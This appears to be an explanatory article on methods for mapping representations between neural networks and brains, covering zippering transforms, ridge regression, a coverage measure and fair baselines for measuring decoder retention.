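The first tests used simulated animals, which were copies of one image network trained from different seeds. Linear maps between the copies predicted activations accurately when these were measured before each layer's nonlinear function, but only moderately well when they were measured after it. At the next layer, the values before the function were again almost linearly related.

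For example, suppose that on three inputs a unit in network A takes the values −1, 1 and 2 before the nonlinear function, and the matching unit in B takes 1, −1 and −2. Multiplying by −1 converts A's values to B's. If the nonlinear function replaces negatives with zero, A's values become 0, 1 and 2, and B's become 1, 0 and 0. No linear rule, even with a constant shift, turns the first list into the second.

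The simulated animals used softplus, a smooth, invertible version of that function. The researchers' solution, the zippering transform, inverts softplus, applies a linear map and reapplies softplus. It predicted responses much better than a linear map alone. A seven-layer network trained on a million examples did little better at prediction and was worse at separating layers. Soft matching, which pairs individual units, did badly at both.

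Thobani and colleagues then tested the methods on data from real brains. The mouse data were electrode recordings from six brain areas in 31 animals shown 118 visual stimuli. An approximate zippering transform predicted responses best, followed by ridge regression (a linear map with a penalty on large weights), and soft matching came last. The human data, from the Natural Scenes Dataset, were responses to 1,000 images in seven visual areas. Here ridge regression did best, perhaps because a voxel averages over so many neurons that the effect of the nonlinear function disappears.

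### Equal accuracy, different dimensions

Two translations can predict a brain's activity equally well on average but recover different parts of it. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect such differences, using 515 images that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw at least three times.

For each person and visual area, they split the repeated recordings into two halves and predicted each half from the other. They repeated this with many splits and used the directions that the predictions recovered most consistently as the reference for that area. The first three directions carried 88.6 per cent of the reference's total weight.

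They then predicted the same area from another person's scans or from a network, and measured how much of each reference direction lay within the space of predicted patterns. This coverage is 1 if the direction lies entirely within that space and 0 if the direction is perpendicular to the space. For example, if the predictions vary only along (1, 0), the reference direction (0.6, 0.8) has a coverage of 0.6², or 0.36.

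Between people, coverage averaged 0.959 for the leading direction and 0.868 for the first ten, with more consistent directions weighted more heavily. A linear map from one person's early and intermediate visual areas can therefore cover most of the reproducible activity in another person's. Coverage differs from retention, though, because predictions can include a direction without being accurate along it.

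Nakamura and colleagues also compared trained image networks with untrained ones of the same architecture. In 29 pairs, the two networks' accuracies in predicting the brain were within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of those pairs, the difference in average coverage was larger than in 90 per cent of equally matched pairs of human brains, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21. A decoder that relies on a direction missing from the untrained network's predictions would fail on them, despite the similar overall accuracy.

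### Are orthogonal maps too strict?

The best family of maps depends partly on how much data is available to fit it. With 1,000 images and 500 voxels in each brain, an unrestricted linear map has two noisy measurements per weight. Between two network layers of 512 units, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 give almost 100 exact measurements per weight. The risk of overfitting an unrestricted linear map is therefore much greater for brains.

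Noise in the sender's recordings also affects the fit. If it makes up half the variance, the least-squares map shrinks the signal by about half, because a large reading is partly due to chance. The translated patterns are then smaller than the receiver's own, which can cause errors in a decoder with a fixed threshold. An orthogonal map keeps the signal at full size but passes on all the noise. It also carries the sender's idiosyncratic activity into the receiver's space, whereas a linear map can drop it.

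For brains, the evidence favours nearly orthogonal maps, which did slightly better than strictly orthogonal ones in Haxby and colleagues' work. Thobani and colleagues' results on human scans show that one-to-one matching of voxels is too strict. Ridge regression was the best of the methods they tried, but they did not test orthogonal maps, so their results don't show which of the two is better.

Orthogonal maps often work between networks trained from different seeds and between text encoders, but they lost much of what linear maps kept between the middle layers of different language models. An affine map is not too flexible for transferring a readout when there are plenty of inputs. A silhouette test like the one for brain areas would help show whether two networks are alike, because a map that fits every layer equally well is poor evidence that any particular layers match.

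### What would a fair comparison of retention measure?

Retention figures for brains and networks often use different baselines. Stitching studies usually compare the stitched network with the receiving network running on its own activations. Brain studies compare the transferred decoder with one trained on the new person's data.

Suppose a two-way decoder is 90 per cent accurate on the person who supplied its training data and 60 per cent accurate on a second person's translated scans. If a decoder trained on the second person's own noisy scans reaches only 62 per cent, retention is 83 per cent by the brain convention and 25 per cent by the stitching convention. The first figure reflects only the accuracy lost by using another person's decoder, while the second also includes the effect of the second person's noisier scans. For networks of similar accuracy, the two conventions give similar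 results.

A fair comparison would show the same photographs to people and networks, train the same kind of linear classifier on one person or network, and run it unchanged on activity translated from another. The reference classifier should have as much training data as the transferred one, which it often doesn't in hyperalignment studies. The brain and network tests should also use the same number of paired examples and dimensions. To match the noise, researchers could add random variation to the networks' activations until responses to repeated presentations of a photograph agree only as well as repeated brain scans do.

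Scores for stitching also need to subtract chance accuracy. Almudévar and Ortega score a stitch by dividing its accuracy by the receiver's. On a two-class task, a stitch that performs at chance would score 0.56 against a receiver with 90 per cent accuracy, although it retains none of the receiver's accuracy above chance.

The comparison should also run in both directions. When Thobani and colleagues used linear maps to predict human brain scans from several vision models, the models scored almost equally well. Predicting the models' activations from the scans produced clear differences between the models, and favoured those whose units are arranged in space somewhat like neurons in the visual cortex. A model can contain everything needed to predict a brain and also many features that the brain lacks, and only predicting the model from the brain reveals those extra features.
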